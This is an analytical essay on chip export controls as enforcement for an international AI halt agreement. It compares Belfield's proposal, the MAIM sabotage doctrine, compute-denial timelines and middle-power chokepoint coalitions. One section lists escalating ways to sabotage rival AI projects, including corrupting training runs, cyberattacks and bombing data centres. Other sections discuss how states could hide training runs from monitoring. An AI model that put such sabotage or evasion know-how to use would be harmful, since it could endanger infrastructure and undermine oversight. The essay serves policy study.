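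Belfield expects members to keep training frontier models, so an outsider that can't buy each new generation of chips would fall behind. Huawei's small share of world chip output supports this. If members stopped training instead, denying China chips would only delay it until it had enough computing power to build the system they feared. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if developers learned to train models across scattered sites or if algorithms improved significantly, and algorithms have been improving quickly.

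He also describes smuggling as relatively small and insignificant, a common view when he wrote the paper in September 2024. But Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power in China by the end of 2025.

### Would chips bring China in?

By McGuire's H200 estimate, members could offer China far more computing power than it can yet make. Chinese companies want foreign chips, as Tencent and Alibaba showed when they lost access to rented ones.

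Beijing is less eager, and kept out H200s even though Washington asked only for a share of the proceeds and some checks on the buyers. A government that turns down chips on those terms seems unlikely to accept foreign inspectors to get them. But the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, and Chinese companies could still rent better ones abroad at the time. An offer of Nvidia's newest chips, made after the remote-access rule had taken full effect, would better test whether Beijing would accept inspectors.

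The offer will also lose value as China's own production grows. One million H100-equivalents would more than double what Huawei adds in 2026. In Epoch AI's most favourable case for China, the same number would add less than a tenth to Huawei's output in 2030. Members who want to use chips as an inducement should therefore offer them soon.

Belfield also suggests a joint AI project of the United States and its allies, which would make the offer less attractive. The project would exclude adversaries, and chipmakers might sell it their newest chips first, or even exclusively for a period. If members adopted both proposals, China could accept the safeguards and still have to wait for the best chips.

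China would also need to believe that complying would give it lasting access to chips. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that governments are putting the credibility of export controls at risk because they now often impose them alone and bargain over them in trade deals. The US approved H200 sales without asking China to regulate AI development. China could reasonably expect to get chips in the next trade deal without accepting safeguards, or expect that accepting them wouldn't stop the US from cutting off chips in the next dispute.

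SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, argues that controls aimed at particular states undermine the legitimacy of older groups of supplier states, whose rules apply to all countries alike. Belfield's safeguards could be neutral on paper, but China would still be accepting rules written by the governments that had cut it off from chips.

Chip access is a much better inducement for the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which have no domestic substitute, than for China. It could still be one part of a larger bargain with China, but members would have to keep any chips they supplied in monitored sites, since China might otherwise use them to train the systems the agreement was meant to prevent.

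### Sabotage for rivals, denial for rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes denying chips to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, but deterring rival powers by threatening to sabotage their most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

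Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superintelligence project would alarm other governments. The state that built the system could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI powers. Rogue actors are less predictable than states, so limiting what they can do is safer than relying on threats.

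They list increasingly serious ways to attack a project:

- spying on a developer's staff and communications
- secretly corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
- openly attacking a data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons
- bombing the data centre or power plant
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that bombing would be necessary, but they think no state could reliably defend against it. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

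Under this plan, China could reject every limit on its own AI and still help keep chips from terrorists and pariah states, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. That could prevent a major power outside the agreement from supplying chips to havens. But China would have to agree on which states were dangerous, and Huawei would have to give up some customers.

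Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause. They also expect states to break a treaty that has no verification or threat of force behind it. That objection is weaker against an agreement with inspections, which they favour. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to open their data centres to inspectors, and they don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

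### Problems of detection and escalation

To deter a rival in this way, a government must know what the rival is training and recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and colleagues say that monitoring rival projects and agreeing on what should trigger an attack are "wicked" problems with no clean technical solution.

If China pooled its chips, a training run of 10^26 FLOP might take less than three weeks, and foreign intelligence services could easily miss it. Supplier control would help because a country with half as many chips would need twice as long for each run.

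Sabotage after the training run would probably be too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of just a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett also warns that developers may learn to spread training over many small clusters, which would give an attacker many sites to find instead of one.

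The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, inside a nuclear-armed state, at a project that might turn out to be harmless. Secret sabotage is less provocative, and training runs fail often enough to conceal it. But a government that doesn't know it has been attacked learns nothing about its rival's resolve, and one whose training run fails by accident might blame a rival.

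*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a response by David Abecassis of MIRI, who argues in the title that MAIM needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. MIRI also warns that states that have agreed to halt may leave the agreement and join the race if they have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will stop a holdout. The coalition could therefore break up if its threat of sabotage is unconvincing.

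*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence may gain time, provided it doesn't undermine cooperation, which the paper treats as essential. That condition is hard to meet when the same governments are trying to negotiate inspections while preparing to damage each other's data centres.

### Denial as bought time

Members could instead assume that the holdout will eventually be able to train the AI systems they have forbidden, and deny it chips to delay this. They would estimate the date at the start of the agreement, revise the estimate at fixed intervals, and decide in advance what each member could do as the date approached.

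Suppose members consider a training run of 10^29 FLOP dangerous. The holdout's government can pool the equivalent of 165,000 H100s, which could complete 10^27 FLOP in six months, about a hundredth of what the dangerous run requires. The crossing-time formula gives a wide range of dates, depending on how quickly efficiency and the holdout's computing grow.

| Case | Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in computing | Crossing time |
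|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 2.5 | 20 months |
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 31 months |
| Slow | 1.5 | 1.5 | 68 months |

Members should set their first deadline by the fast case, because acting too late would be worse than acting too early. If they need eight months to agree on new measures and put them into effect, they have to decide by month 12.

Suppose they find at that review that the holdout's computing has grown 2.5-fold and efficiency has improved threefold. The gap has shrunk from 100-fold to about 13-fold. If both rates continue, the holdout will close it in another 15 months, in month 27 instead of month 31. Members might then stop servicing the holdout's chipmaking machines. If that ended all growth in its computing, the remaining time would rise from 15 months to 28. The real gain would be smaller because the factories would run down gradually.

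Growth in computing is easier to measure than improvement in algorithms, because chip factories are large and their suppliers keep records. Members might not detect a secret improvement in algorithms until the holdout released a model, if they detected it at all. The estimates that Barnett cites range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those extremes, members would have to lower a training limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^22 within a year. The lower limit is barely above the range that the MIRI draft leaves unregulated.

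Such uncertainty makes annual meetings too infrequent. MIRI's proposed agreement would let its technical body change the limits immediately, and the changes would stay in force for 30 days unless the governing council objected. Members could also let that body hold a review early if a new model or a captured shipment suggested that the holdout was advancing faster than expected.

Barnett warns that the holdout would also have a reason to stockpile chips before denial began. At the middle rates, doubling its stock would shorten the crossing time by about five months. Members should therefore restrict sales before they finish negotiating.

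### When the time runs out

The agreement would have to specify what members will do if they estimate that the holdout is about to reach the forbidden capability. They could tighten the embargo and offer better terms for joining. Neither step would do much harm if the estimate proved wrong, so the agreement could make both automatic.

Letting members resume their own development is riskier. The threat is credible because many members would want to resume anyway, so the holdout can't expect to gain a lasting lead by waiting. But a member that regretted the halt would have a reason to exaggerate the holdout's progress. Members could require independent evidence and a new vote before anyone resumed.

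MIRI's agreement would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. These threats might work against a small state, but carrying out the later ones against China or the United States would bring the same risk of war as MAIM. If members committed to those steps automatically, leaders would have little room to correct a mistake. Deciding at the time whether to take them would be safer, though the country outside the agreement might doubt that members would ever act.

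The value of the delay depends on what members do with it. Thirty-one months would probably be enough to train inspectors and install monitoring equipment in data centres, but it would not be enough to develop and widely deploy chips that securely measure their own use. Research on making superintelligence safe could easily take longer too.

Barnett rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, but considers a state's refusal to accept inspection reversible. Members of an agreement could slow algorithmic progress by restricting their own research, though they could not undo it. During that delay, a new government in the state that refused, or a frightening accident, might change that state's policy.

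### If the United States is the holdout

It would be very late to start denying chips to the United States, which will probably gain about 18 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2026, judging by Epoch AI's figures. If American companies could connect a quarter of them well enough, they could complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in about two months and one of 10^29 FLOP in 21 months.

Other states could still slow further growth through an embargo. Suppose a dangerous system needed 100 times the computing that the United States could devote to it. If American computing kept growing 3.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the United States would have enough computing for the system in two years. If efficiency kept improving at that rate but the country got no new chips, it would take a little over four years. The table shows what the four most important foreign suppliers could contribute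 to an embargo.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When the loss would hurt | Main exposure to American pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging of Nvidia's chips | Within months | Relies on American arms and support against China |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Within months, though Micron would still supply some | American military protection |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools, wafers and chemicals | Months for chemicals, years for tools | American military protection, Nvidia chips |
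| Netherlands | Lithography machines and their servicing | Years for machines, sooner for servicing | American parts and technology inside the machines |

Taiwan could do the most damage by withholding chips from the United States, but it also faces the greatest risk because it depends on the United States to deter a Chinese attack. It would be unlikely to start a trade war over AI policy. South Korea and Japan have similar reasons for caution, and cutting off their best customers would be expensive even if the United States didn't retaliate.

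### What the Dutch got from ASML

The Netherlands looks stronger, because no other country makes EUV machines. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Harvard researcher Dylan tested how much influence this gave the Dutch by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about the negotiations of 2022 to 2024. In those negotiations, the United States wanted the Netherlands to restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China.

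The Dutch agreed to controls in January 2023 but introduced them only in June, and ASML continued some shipments until January 2024. The Dutch seemed to benefit at first, as China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. But American officials told Dylan that both governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some export licences after Washington complained about the shipments.

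The United States could also have imposed its own rules on ASML's machines from the beginning. One official called that power a "pistol on the table". The officials said Washington held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

Washington has this power because ASML's machines contain so much American technology. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, and ASML manufactures the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch stopped deliveries to the United States, Washington could cut off parts that ASML needs to supply any customer. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML would struggle without American components, software and customers.

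Bond University, in Australia, has published a contrary view, that the United States doesn't control the most important lever in the chip contest. This is true of the finished chipmaking machine, which Washington can buy only from the Netherlands. But the Dutch can't make it alone, so each side could hurt the other, and the Dutch economy is much smaller.

Dylan's evidence comes largely from officials who had reason to present their own side as strong, and it concerns a dispute about selling to China, not about cutting off the United States. It still supports Dylan's three conditions for real influence. A middle power needs something the leading power can't easily replace, it must lose less than the leading power if trade stops, and it must withstand retaliation in other areas for long enough to matter. ASML meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

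### Proposals to pool chokepoints

Several writers think middle powers would do better by working together. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that they combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Japanese equipment with other assets, such as Canadian and Norwegian energy. He considers this a cheaper first step than a $500 billion project to build a rival AI laboratory. He concedes that the United States might pick off the members one by one.

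These ideas became more urgent in June 2026. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. DW reported that the American "kill switch" had stunned allies. Washington later lifted the restrictions.

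*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) concludes that chokepoints are useful to middle powers in almost any future. They matter most if AI advances quickly and only a few developers have the best systems, because the United States would then have the strongest reasons to keep those systems to itself. The research group Forethought imagines a deal in which allies supply chips in return for access to frontier AI. To make the deal last, allies would have switches that could destroy American data centres if Washington broke its word. The United States would have to accept those switches while it still needed the allies' chips.

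All these plans seek access to American AI. A coalition that wanted to limit American AI would need a different demand, and might make further deliveries of chips and memory depend on inspections of American training runs. Continued supply would then give the United States a reason to join an agreement, as chip sales would for China. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI. They would have a strong interest in a settlement, though they might urge Washington to punish the coalition instead.

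Brookings expects Washington to threaten licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms for cloud computing and tariffs on semiconductors, and to use security relationships to discourage members. Even Japan's national project for robotics models plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings advises middle powers to diversify their suppliers and build up stocks, but not to use their chokepoints as weapons, because that would provoke the confrontation they need to avoid.

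The United States is also organising the same suppliers. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for AI, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. A draft State Department letter, described in *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026), would warn 35 countries that they can't also join China's rival AI body. Brookings points out that the draft rules out any "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", which could include a coalition of middle powers. Reuters, which revealed the draft, could not establish whether Washington would send it.

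China could strengthen such a coalition with its market, its rare earths and its own chips. But Taiwan and Japan would then have to rely on China, the country they most fear, to defy the United States, which protects them. A coalition without China would be easier to form, but the United States could break it up much more easily. Its best chance would be to bargain before the United States decided to stay outside the agreement, while American companies still needed every chip and memory stack they could buy.

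### What each design assumes about the strongest outsider

| Design | Assumption about the outsider | What would defeat the design |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | It stays behind while members advance, and wants foreign chips enough to accept safeguards | Members halt, or the outsider prefers its own chips |
| Sabotage for rivals, denial for rogue actors | It fears sabotage, can't hide its training runs and also wants to keep chips from rogue actors | A short or hidden run, or an attack that starts a war |
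| Denial as bought time | It will catch up, at a rate that members can estimate | A secret advance in algorithms, or members who waste the delay |
| Middle-power coalition seeking access to American AI | The United States needs its suppliers more than they need its technology and protection | Separate deals between Washington and individual members |
| Middle-power coalition seeking limits on American AI | The United States does not yet have enough chips to train a dangerous system | Existing American data centres are already sufficient |
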